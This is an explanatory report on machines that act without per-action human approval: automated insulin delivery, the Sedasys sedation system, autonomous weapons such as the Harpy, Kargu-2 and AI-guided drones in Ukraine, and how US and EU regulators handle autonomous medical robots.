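The gap between the groups was widest at 5 a.m., when the automated group was typically in range 89% of the time and the other group 62%. The system was most useful while patients were asleep, when they weren't eating and couldn't approve its actions.

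In March 2019, during the same trial, Brown and colleagues found a software error that could stop insulin for up to several hours or cause a wrong dose when delivery restarted. They switched off the automation for 33 patients, typically for two weeks, until an update was ready. The error caused no serious harm, but it had put every patient using the software at risk.

### Closing the loop at mealtimes

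A fully closed loop also has to detect meals and dose insulin for them, which is hard because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026), a review of 69 studies, found that detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes. In the median study, the software caught 88% of meals, but 7% of the meals it detected had never happened. Insulin given for a false detection can push glucose dangerously low. Much of this evidence comes from simulated patients.

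Real patients did better than those delays might suggest. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) had 73 adults with type 1 diabetes use an open-source system for 12 weeks while announcing their meals. Half then stopped announcing them. After another 12 weeks, their glucose was in range 66% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had continued. Because the trial was small, stopping could reduce time in range by as much as six percentage points, or about an hour and a half a day, or not at all.

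Some fully closed-loop insulin systems give the user an optional control. In a 2025 study of 24 adolescents, *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, the system needed no carbohydrate counts and worked out each person's insulin sensitivity by itself. Users could still press "Boost" or "Ease Off" for more or less aggressive dosing, but the researchers told them not to do this routinely.

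Companies also want to use automated insulin delivery for type 2 diabetes, in which the body usually still makes some insulin. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 participants and found a gain of 22 percentage points in time in range. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of 26 dialysis patients in which a fully closed loop kept glucose in range 53% of the time, compared with 38% on conventional treatment. One patient had a severe glucose low during the closed-loop period, but the algorithm was not running at the time.

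Larger trials have begun. Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D* reports that the American company Insulet is enrolling up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes and plans to apply for US clearance in 2027. In November, its competitor MiniMed (2026) announced clearance of a pump that can give correction doses every five minutes, but still described its fully closed loop as investigational.

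### Sedasys: allowed to give less, but not more

Sedasys gave propofol, a fast-acting sedative, to patients having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and in the United States its label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. Sedasys was meant to let the gut specialist's team use propofol.

According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), a clinician entered a dose rate. The machine calculated a starting dose from that rate and the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes, and then continued at the chosen rate. It tracked oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset, to check that they could still respond.

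If the patient's oxygen or breathing began to fall, Sedasys paused the propofol and later resumed it at a lower rate. If the problem became serious, it stopped the propofol and a clinician had to restart it. Only a clinician could raise the rate, within limits that included a three-minute wait between increases. The machine sounded an alarm for low blood pressure but did not change the dose, because reducing it is not always the right response.

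The FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010, against the advice of its outside panel, and approved it in 2013 with restrictions. Patients had to be adults who were healthy or had only mild illness, the person giving the sedation needed special training, and an anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available. In the main trial, colonoscopy patients on Sedasys had less trouble with low oxygen than patients on the usual drugs, but more of them were sedated more deeply than intended.

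The FDA left open the possibility of dropping the requirement for an anaesthesia professional if two follow-up studies went well. It was testing whether staff responded to the machine's alarms as well as whether the machine worked. In one study, a single confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm would have been enough to keep the requirement.

Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) estimated that 15 million Americans were candidates for the procedures. The company launched SEDASYS in October 2014 and withdrew it in March 2016. Gapinski (2016) reports that only four facilities took part in the initial rollout and that the company denied that safety played any role in the withdrawal.

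How American hospitals were paid was a large part of the problem. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per case, while an anaesthesia provider cost $600 to $2,000. But the provider billed separately, and the hospital had to pay for Sedasys out of its fixed fee for the procedure, so Sedasys cost the hospital more. Gapinski also cites fear of lawsuits, the narrow range of eligible patients and a restructuring at Johnson & Johnson. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) lists resistance from doctors and nurses as another reason. One Seattle hospital had used the machine in more than 8,000 procedures and was sorry to lose it.

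No successor to Sedasys has reached the American market. In June 2026, Innolitics' *PDR · Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System*, a copy of FDA records, still listed Sedasys as the only device in its category.

In a trial with 120 young children, *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, software adjusted the propofol dose according to a monitor of brain activity. It kept the children at the right depth of anaesthesia for more of the time than anaesthesiologists did by hand, and it changed the dose more often. Outside the United States, many anaesthetists use pumps that calculate how fast to give propofol to reach a chosen concentration in the body. *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*, a 2022 review, notes that these pumps were not approved in the United States. The pumps do not measure the patient's response,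 so the anaesthetist still has to judge it and adjust the target concentration.

### What takes the place of approval

All three devices do one narrow job within fixed limits, which regulators examine before sale. They differ in who can intervene. Sedasys had a human on the loop in the same room. An insulin pump user is on the loop while awake and can override the pump or eat sugar, but is out of the loop while asleep. With a defibrillator, everyone is out of the loop, and the patient may be unconscious when it fires.

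Records partly make up for the lack of prior approval. A defibrillator stores the heart signals around each shock, so a doctor can later judge whether the shock was appropriate and change the settings. In the study that reported the 7.1% figure, one patient's doctors turned off all treatment after an inappropriate shock. Insulin pumps upload their data, which lets a clinic review weeks of doses that nobody approved. These reviews happen after the device has acted, so they can only prevent later mistakes.

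The patient's consent also matters more than in most of medicine, because nobody will ask again before the device acts. Someone who accepts a defibrillator accepts that some of its shocks may be mistakes, and the same person benefits if it works.

Fully closed insulin loops may remove the other main safeguard, which is that a clinician chooses the settings for each patient. According to MedTech Dive, Insulet defines a fully closed loop as one that, among other things, does not need clinicians to set it up initially or adjust it later. A doctor would still decide who gets the pump, but the company's software and the patient's glucose readings would determine how aggressively it doses.

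## Which weapons choose and strike targets with no operator approving the strike?

A few weapons have chosen and struck targets without an operator's approval for decades. Warships carry guns that can shoot down missiles on their own, and an Israeli drone has hunted radars without a pilot since the 1990s. Russia and Ukraine now fly many drones that use AI, but with most of them a person picks the target and the software only finishes the attack. AI drones that pick their own targets are newer and much rarer. Nearly everything the public knows about them comes from wreckage, or from governments and companies with an interest in how the weapons are perceived.

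### Guns that fire at incoming missiles

The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar, as a ship's last defence against missiles since 1980. It is the best-known example of a close-in weapon system. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, writes that the United States and more than two dozen other militaries have such systems, and that many versions have an automatic mode. Normally an operator identifies the incoming missiles or aircraft and fires at them. If too many arrive at once, the operator can switch to automatic mode, in which the computer picks the targets and fires unless it is stopped with an override switch.

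The automatic mode exists because there is so little time to respond. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, so a gun with an effective range of about a mile has roughly five seconds to hit it. In that time a person would have to notice the missile on a screen, decide that it was hostile and press a button, and perhaps do the same for another missile coming from the other side.

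The crew therefore approves the use of automatic mode rather than each burst of fire, much as a cardiologist approves the use of a defibrillator rather than each shock. Unlike the cardiologist, the crew is present when the machine acts. In US terms, a Phalanx in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But five seconds is little time for a veto, and the override switch is probably more useful for ending automatic mode than for preventing a particular burst.

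Horowitz notes that countries have used these guns for decades without opposition. They protect ships and bases from fast incoming objects, and at sea few of those objects carry people. Mistakes can still kill, as when an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

### The Harpy and its radars

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect a radar's signal, fly to the source and destroy it. Its operators decide when to launch it, where to send it and what type of radar it should look for. The Harpy attacks if a radar of that type is switched on in the area, so its operators may not know at launch what it will hit.

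The Harpy fits the US definition of an autonomous weapon well, because "any radar of this type" is a class of targets, not a specific group that an operator has selected. Horowitz and Just Security say only that it "arguably" is one. Horowitz hesitates partly because "select" is hard to define: if a homing munition selects its target, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

Horowitz is also fairly unconcerned about weapons of this kind. A person still decides to launch the munition, presumably with enough information, and the Harpy's software is too simple to do anything very surprising. The surroundings are harder to predict, and Horowitz concedes that the Harpy will destroy a radar on top of a school just as it would one on a military base.

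Like a defibrillator, the Harpy waits for one kind of signal and then acts. A doctor chooses the defibrillator's patient, but the Harpy's operators choose a signal and a place without choosing who will be near the radar. How much this matters depends on how well the operators know the area and how long the drone searches it. Horowitz accepts that a munition able to loiter for days instead of hours would raise different questions.

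### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021, journalists around the world asked whether the Kargu-2 had become the first robot to kill people on its own. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that explodes close to its target, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. Unlike the Harpy, which attacks equipment, it is designed for use against people, as the law professor Hitoshi Nasu points out in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021).

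The news reports were based on two sentences in a document of more than 500 pages, the 2021 report of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The panel was describing how the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. In the first sentence, it wrote that combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. In the second, it described the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

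Both sentences are less definite than the headlines were. The first contains an "or", so it would still be true if remote-controlled drones had made all the attacks. The second describes how people had programmed the weapons, not what happened on a particular day. A weapon that attacks without a data link also doesn't necessarily choose its own target. A fire-and-forget missile needs no link, but a person has picked what it will hit. The word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 searched for targets, but the panel gives no example. Nasu notes that the panel does not say for certain that unsupervised drones killed anyone.

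The claim about the Kargu-2 is also thinly sourced. In the UN document it has no footnote, only a pointer to an annex about the drone. A news story, Aviation Week's *UN*, says that a footnote attributes the claim to a single confidential source, but that footnote belongs to a later sentence, about Turkish equipment jamming the drones of Haftar's forces.

STM denies the story. Its chief executive said that the drone attacks only when an operator presses a button, and that the operator can cancel, according to The EurAsian Times. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), unnamed Turkish military sources said that the drones flew to the target area by themselves but operators decided on the strikes. Ismail Demir, a senior Turkish defence official, also denied that the Kargu-2 attacks autonomously. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said that the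 Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for issuing the final order.

These people all had reasons to deny it, since Turkey was breaking a UN arms embargo in Libya and STM had a product to protect. STM's own marketing gives some reason to doubt its denial. When the story broke, the company was advertising on its website that the Kargu-2 operates in an autonomous mode and uses AI to identify a target. It now advertises swarms of drones that autonomously detect targets, divide tasks and carry out coordinated attacks. But marketing is weak evidence too, because arms companies like to make their products sound advanced.

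An autonomous drone looks like any other drone, as UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* observes, so people on the ground could hardly have told whether an operator was connected to it. Showing that would take the drone's software and flight record, or honest testimony from its operators, and none of these has become public. The Kargu-2 was in Libya and may well have been able to attack without a link to an operator, but it is not known whether it ever attacked someone whom no person had chosen.

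The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's side in breach of the embargo. It identified the Harpy in April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2. The headlines were about the Kargu-2, although the Harpy is much more clearly an autonomous weapon.

### How jamming led to terminal guidance

In Ukraine, radio jamming was the main reason for the push towards autonomy. Both armies rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap flying bombs that a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, which both armies jam so heavily along the front that many drones fail before reaching a target.

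Drones can get around radio jamming in several ways. Russia was first to make large-scale use of drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. It has also used groups of drones that relay each other's signals. Ukraine has put more effort into software on the drone. A drone that doesn't need a radio link also doesn't reveal where its pilot is, and pilots have become prime targets.

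The usual form of this software is terminal guidance, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears in the video, then marks it. The software tracks the marked object from one image to the next and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both sides now use terminal guidance routinely. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its link in November 2025 and went on to hit the target its operator had selected, which was probably a Russian tank.

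Some drones resemble fire-and-forget missiles: a person is involved when the drone gets its target, but can't intervene once the link is lost. Such a drone would count as semi-autonomous under US policy.

The distinction gets harder to apply when the drone loses sight of its target. If a marked tank drives behind some trees and a tank comes out on the other side, the software has to judge whether it is the same one. Some drones start with much vaguer instructions. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, from September 2026, describes an operator guiding a drone to the target's area, where it can search for and identify the target without contact. Whether a person chose the target then depends on whether the operator had in mind one known vehicle or any military truck on that road.

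Something like this may already happen on long-range missions. Another expert told UNN that AI selects and recognises targets in practically every video Ukrainian drone units release of strikes on distant Russian supply lines. Ukraine's defence ministry says its long-range drones switch from manual to autonomous control on their final approach and analyse live video to identify military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Neither account makes clear how narrowly a person had defined the target beforehand.

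### Who supplies the numbers

The best-known terminal guidance device in Ukraine is the TFL-1, a small computer and camera made by The Fourth Law. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that the TFL-1 takes control for the last 500 metres and that dozens of Ukrainian military units use the company's drone. The Fourth Law, which sells the device, says it makes a drone two to five times as likely to hit, but the improvement depends heavily on how bad the jamming was and how well the pilots did without it.

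Soldiers are less enthusiastic. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield*, a pilot with the callsign Jazz said that about half of the first 20 strikes with the TFL-1 had succeeded. That could still be a big improvement over manual control, but the sample is small and there is no figure for the same pilots flying by hand. Another pilot, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that worked poorly against moving vehicles.

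The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a test against moving vehicles. In September 2026, seven companies each had to fly a drone for two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. A company passed if it hit the vehicle in two out of three attempts, and six of the seven passed. This common test was useful but not very strict, since a drone that hits only half the time would have a 50% chance of passing.

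The ministry also said successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no starting number, so the increase could be from 50 strikes or from 5,000. The ministry buys these systems and wants more of them, so it has a reason to show them succeeding. A weapons specialist writing in Salon says there are no reliable estimates of how many AI drones either side has. AI drones seem to be a small share of the millions of drones the two armies have used.

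Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026, announced that a new interceptor had shot down Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. He said it automated 95% of the process, which describes the degree of automation, not the success rate. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* explains that an operator selects the Shahed and the interceptor does the rest. The new interceptor is therefore less autonomous in choosing its target than a Phalanx in automatic mode.

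### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters that its agents had smuggled close to the bases in trucks. According to Just Security, the drones' software could adjust the flight path after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets by camera, and detonate on impact. Operators still selected the final groups of targets on their screens.

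That last step makes Spiderweb semi-autonomous under the US definitions. The aircraft parked at one airfield are a clear case of a specific target group because they stay in place, unlike tanks that scatter before the drones arrive.

In June 2025, the drones used in Spiderweb were among the most autonomous in the war. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published that month, found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify a target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* similarly found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

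### The V2U

The clearest exception was the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia began using in early 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. Ukrainian analysts found a small computer made by the American chip company Nvidia in the wreckage. The V2U's software can reportedly recognise objects, track them and select targets.

According to Salon, V2Us that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment an operator would need to control them. This is good evidence that nobody could have approved a strike at the last moment or called the drone back. It is weaker evidence that the V2U chose its target, because a drone without a radio could also be flying to fixed coordinates or using a stored photograph to find one particular building. Whether the V2U chooses targets depends on its software, and most public information about that software comes from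 Ukrainian intelligence, which is on the other side of the war.

### The drone at the petrol station

A similar weapon later killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On July 6, 2026, about six small Russian Molniya drones flew into the city without transmitting any radio signals. One was heading for a petrol station but missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

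Kramer (2026), in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that Ukrainian investigators had concluded that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station. Once it was close, its software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks. The investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator. Because the drones' Nvidia minicomputers were not encrypted, the investigators could examine the terrain images used for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drones had learned to recognise and attack.

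This evidence is much better than any produced for the Kargu-2, but it has gaps. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model, but the photographs were of two other drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. A Jetson Orin is a general-purpose computer that costs a few hundred dollars, so finding one does not prove what it was doing. The code is the most important evidence, but only Ukrainian officials and the experts working with them have described it.

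Even if every detail is right, people disagree about whether to call the drone fully autonomous. Kramer does, but Salon calls this a "less comprehensive form" of autonomous targeting than the V2U's, since people had selected the petrol station and the software picked only the exact point to aim at. Salon's description fits the facts better because the operators knew which petrol station they were attacking. Similarly, a soldier who fires a missile at a tank has chosen the target, even if the missile's guidance system aims it at the turret.

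But the comparison with the tank is imperfect, because a turret is part of the tank, while a petrol station contains many separate objects as well as customers. An operator who watched the video to the end could have seen people nearby and turned the drone away, whereas the software, as far as anyone has described it, was searching for propane tanks.

The three victims died because the drone missed its target and hit an apartment wall, which neither its operators nor its software had chosen. A remote pilot might also have missed, and Russian attacks with other weapons have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians. But Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

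### What Ukraine says about its own drones

Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukrainian forces were also testing in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, AI that selects targets independently. According to Meduza, no deaths from attacks by these systems had been reported.

The ministry, however, said in its announcement about the September tests that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". The two statements can both be true if the tests in Crimea were an exception to the general practice, or if "the decision to carry out a strike" means only the decision to send a drone. With terminal guidance, the person who decides has seen the vehicle, whereas a person who sends a drone that searches by itself has decided that something in a certain area should be hit.

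Developers have been more open about this. A developer known as Walrus, who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides already had the capability but were not using it widely. Walrus expected that to change within 18 months. In the NPR interview, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, said the company's image recognition lets a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one autonomously. He described these as if an operator could simply select among them, which is nearly true technically.

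### Armed ground robots

Small tracked or wheeled robots with machine guns also fight on the ground in Ukraine. An operator drives them and fires the gun while watching a video feed. Because a person makes each decision to shoot, they are robots more in the everyday sense than in the sense used here. There is no well-documented case of one firing on a target it chose itself.

Choosing targets would be harder for a ground robot than for most drones. A drone looking for tanks has a large, distinctive shape to find, while a robot guarding a trench mostly faces people on foot, who may be hiding, wounded or trying to surrender. An engineer quoted by RBC-Ukraine called reliable AI targeting "extremely difficult", especially when it involves recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics.

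A mistake by a self-firing machine gun could also be worse than one by an attack drone. The drone destroys itself, so each launch causes at most one explosion, but someone who switched on the gun would approve an unknown number of shots at an unknown number of people. Horowitz separates munitions from "platforms", such as ships or aircraft that fire munitions of their own, and finds autonomy in platforms more troubling. An armed ground robot is a platform by that definition.

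Interest in these machines is growing. In autumn 2026, C4ISRNET featured an interview with a former Ukrainian defence minister about a new "Army of Robots" initiative.

### One drone, two settings

Anduril's Altius drones can fly a whole mission alone, but the company said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Software called Lattice connects the Altius 600 and 700. According to Just Security, the drones can recognise and track targets by themselves and hunt in coordinated groups, with one person commanding a whole team. By the company's account, then, people were using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, so it may be hard to tell from a weapon's hardware whether an operator approves its strikes.

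That is a seller's account from three years ago. If it was accurate, the two kinds of weapon differed by a rule and a setting. Earlier versions of another American loitering munition, the Switchblade 600, were similar but more limited. They could pursue a selected target after losing their link, but operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive.

The operator's role in other weapons can also depend on the mode. The Phalanx has a switch between its normal and automatic modes. The TFL-1 has three modes, one of them for manual tracking. According to the Hindustan Times, a drone with terminal guidance and a drone that chooses its own target can have the same body, camera and computer, and differ only in the software and in whether a person made the final decision. An inspector who took the drone apart would have to read the code to tell which kind it was, and even then might not know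 which mode the operator had used.

Settings are also easier to change than hardware, and jamming gives armies a reason to change the one that requires operator approval. An operator needs a link to the drone to approve each strike. If the enemy cuts that link before the operator has approved a target, the drone can either abort the attack or continue without approval. An army that loses most of its drones this way will be tempted to let them attack without approval, and it may not need to buy anything new to do so.

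### The United States, China and Israel

The United States openly uses defensive weapons that can fire by themselves, such as the Phalanx. It is less clear whether it has offensive ones in service. Just Security knows of no report that the military has used any, and interprets American policy to mean that it does not currently authorise them. But the Pentagon has not said so directly, and its policy allows such weapons if senior officials approve. Just Security also mentions projects that could eventually produce them, including one for armed, uncrewed jet skis.

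The largest American programme in this area is for uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Hindustan Times reports that the Air Force ordered two designs into production in June 2026 and wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. In October, an F-22 pilot gave one of them broad tactical instructions in flight, and its software determined how to carry them out. The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous. One of the two designs has switched between two companies' software in mid-air, so its current behaviour is a poor guide to how it will behave in five years. The Pentagon is also setting up a command for autonomous warfare, which C4ISRNET describes as a response to slow military purchasing, but the command's creation does not show that any particular weapon is allowed to choose targets.

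China bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s, so for about three decades it has owned weapons that choose which radars to attack. There is little solid information about anything newer. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, with software that lets them plan new flight paths when jammed. One person could hardly approve 200 separate strikes in a short attack. But the broadcast covered the drones' flight and did not establish whether they can pick targets or whether the army would let them. State television also has an interest in making the swarm look impressive.

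Israel built the Harpy, so it has had for longer than almost any other country a weapon that chooses and strikes targets without an operator's approval. Most recent reporting on Israel and AI concerns software that proposes targets for people to approve, not weapons that strike by themselves. Public sources do not show how often Israel has launched the Harpy in combat, or what its operators must know about an area before launching it.

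## What do regulators require before a medical robot may act alone?

To sell a medical robot in the United States, a company has to satisfy the FDA. In the European Union it usually has to satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to check devices. Both assess whether the device is safe and works for the use its maker states, and they consider autonomy only if it affects safety or how well the device works.

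A new kind of robot normally treats its first patients in a trial. In the United States, a trial of a device that could seriously harm people needs permission from the FDA and an ethics board. SRT-H, which has clipped and cut only tissue outside the body, would have to pass such a trial before anyone could sell it.

### Three American routes to market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). It regulates surgical robots as class II, and most of them reach the market by a route called 510(k), after a section of US law. The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ only if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

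If a moderate-risk device has no suitable predicate, the maker can use the De Novo route. The FDA then classifies the device by its risks and writes special rules for its type. Later devices can use it as their predicate. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, for which the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective.

Devices that act by themselves have come to market by all three routes.

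| Route | What the maker must show | Devices that act by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to an older one | TSolution One, which mills bone |
| De Novo | No predicate exists, and special rules can control the risks | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue; Control-IQ, which adjusts insulin |
| Premarket approval | Evidence on the device itself shows that it is safe and effective | Implanted defibrillators; Sedasys, which gave a sedative |

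The strictness of regulatory review does not closely follow a device's autonomy. Control-IQ changes insulin doses while the patient sleeps, yet the FDA put it in class II in 2019. Breast implants are in the stricter class III, although they have no autonomous functions.

### Autonomy in small steps

In 1993 the FDA cleared its first surgical robot, a camera-holding arm called AESOP, as a class II device through the 510(k) route, which set the precedent. According to *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, 44 of the 49 robots in the review came to market through 510(k) and five through De Novo.

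Each 510(k) application compares a device with a predicate, which may have been cleared by comparison with an older device. Small differences can therefore add up to a large one, which critics call predicate creep. A camera arm that the surgeon steers could lead to one that follows the surgeon's instruments, and then perhaps to one that moves tissue out of the way. The second kind already exists. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026) describes the Maestro system, a 510(k) device whose software recognises surgical instruments and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen one in the centre of the picture.

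A 510(k) application often contains no results from patients. Only 19 of the 49 robots in the review had clinical data. The share rose with autonomy, from 13 of 42 robots at level 1 to three of four at level 2 and all three at level 3. The rise is mildly reassuring, but levels 2 and 3 include only seven robots, and the figures don't show how good the data were.

The creep has a limit, at least on paper. Agler, who works at the FDA, warns companies that adding autonomy may change a device's class, so a class II device may need premarket approval. This could happen if software takes over a decision that the surgeon made when using the predicate device, because the FDA would then have to assess whether the software decides well. The 2024 review reports speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 would be placed in class III. It adds that the cost could shut out smaller companies and leave behind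 specialties with small markets.

Agler lists several kinds of evidence that could help: bench tests, animal and clinical studies, measurements of precision, validation of the algorithm, and human factors testing, which examines how people use the device. Human factors testing is important for autonomous robots because of another risk Agler lists, that a machine carries out an error before the user can interrupt it. If a robot's safety depends on a surgeon pressing stop, testing the robot alone doesn't show whether the surgeon can do so in time.

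### Changing the software later

A company that retrains its robot's software after the robot is on sale ordinarily needs to submit a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Because AI software can change often, the FDA also lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

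*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that companies can include such a plan in an application by any of the three routes. FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final but, like all FDA guidance, not binding.

When the FDA approves a company's plan for changing a device, it agrees to a class of future changes without seeing each one, much as a surgeon approves a robot's plan rather than each of its movements. The changes are supposed to preserve the device's intended use, so a company could use a plan to make a robot aim better, but probably not to let it start cutting without a surgeon.

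### Guidance in progress

Much of the FDA's other advice on autonomous and AI-enabled devices is unfinished. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers what companies should submit and how they should manage such software over its lifetime, has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency wants to finalise it in the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

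The FDA wants to finalise its guidance on surgical robots in the same year. It published the 50-page draft in September 2026. The draft covers delays between command and movement, control of the instruments' position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training, among other things (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked for looser cybersecurity requirements and for answers on animal testing and simulation.

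FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announced a public workshop for December 2 and 3 on how to weigh the benefits and risks of medical robots that act autonomously or that a surgeon operates from far away. The agency invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to describe their experience, which suggests that it is still collecting views on the subject.

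A US discussion paper from August 2026 goes furthest in tying requirements to autonomy, though it covers only devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a grid that rates devices by what they do, from giving information to acting entirely by themselves, and by how serious the consequences of an error would be. The FDA would treat a device that acts under a clinician's continuous supervision differently from one that acts alone.

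The paper also borrows from the way doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, and its maker would then have to confirm that it works in realistic clinical conditions. For some devices, this could mean running the software on old patient records, or alongside clinicians without letting it affect care. Both methods are better suited to software that reads scans than to surgical robots, because a recording of an operation can't show how tissue would have responded to the robot's movements instead of the surgeon's.

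None of this is policy yet, and it isn't clear that the FDA would count a robot like SRT-H as generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives two examples of autonomous action, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders.

### What the FDA leaves to others

The FDA judges the device and its stated use, but others govern how surgeons use it. Hospitals decide which of their surgeons may operate with a robot and how much training they need. State boards license doctors and can discipline them. Insurers decide what to pay for, which can matter as much as approval, as it did for the makers of Sedasys.

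American doctors may also generally use a legally sold device for a purpose that the FDA has not reviewed. A company can't market a robot for unsupervised surgery without the FDA's authorisation. But the FDA has little direct power over a surgeon who starts an authorised robot and leaves the room, though the hospital and the licensing board do have such power. The FDA can sometimes attach conditions to a device's use, as it did with Sedasys.

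This division of labour assumes that the device is a tool and the doctor makes the medical decisions, but a level 4 robot would make some of those decisions itself. The 2024 review notes a concern that such robots might count as practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. It suggests that medical societies work with regulators and engineers to decide how to evaluate these robots.

### No ceiling on autonomy

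Neither American nor European law sets a maximum level of autonomy for medical robots, and the 0-to-5 autonomy scale has no legal force in either place. A general ban on machines that treat patients without a person's approval would also ban automatic defibrillators. In practice, a company may give a robot as much autonomy as it can show to be safe enough for the robot's stated use.

The FDA's term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" can suggest that a surgeon controls the robot throughout. The agency has preferred it since 2015 because, in its view, the robots it had cleared needed the surgeon's direct and continuous control. Even then, that description fit the TSolution One poorly. The September 2026 draft still uses the term.

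Under US law, software that only gives recommendations to a health professional is not a medical device if the professional can independently review the reasons for them and the software meets certain other conditions. A machine that carries out the treatment can't use this exemption.

### European device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. For all but the simplest devices, a notified body examines the maker's quality system and technical documents, including its evaluation of the clinical evidence. If the notified body issues a certificate, the maker can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

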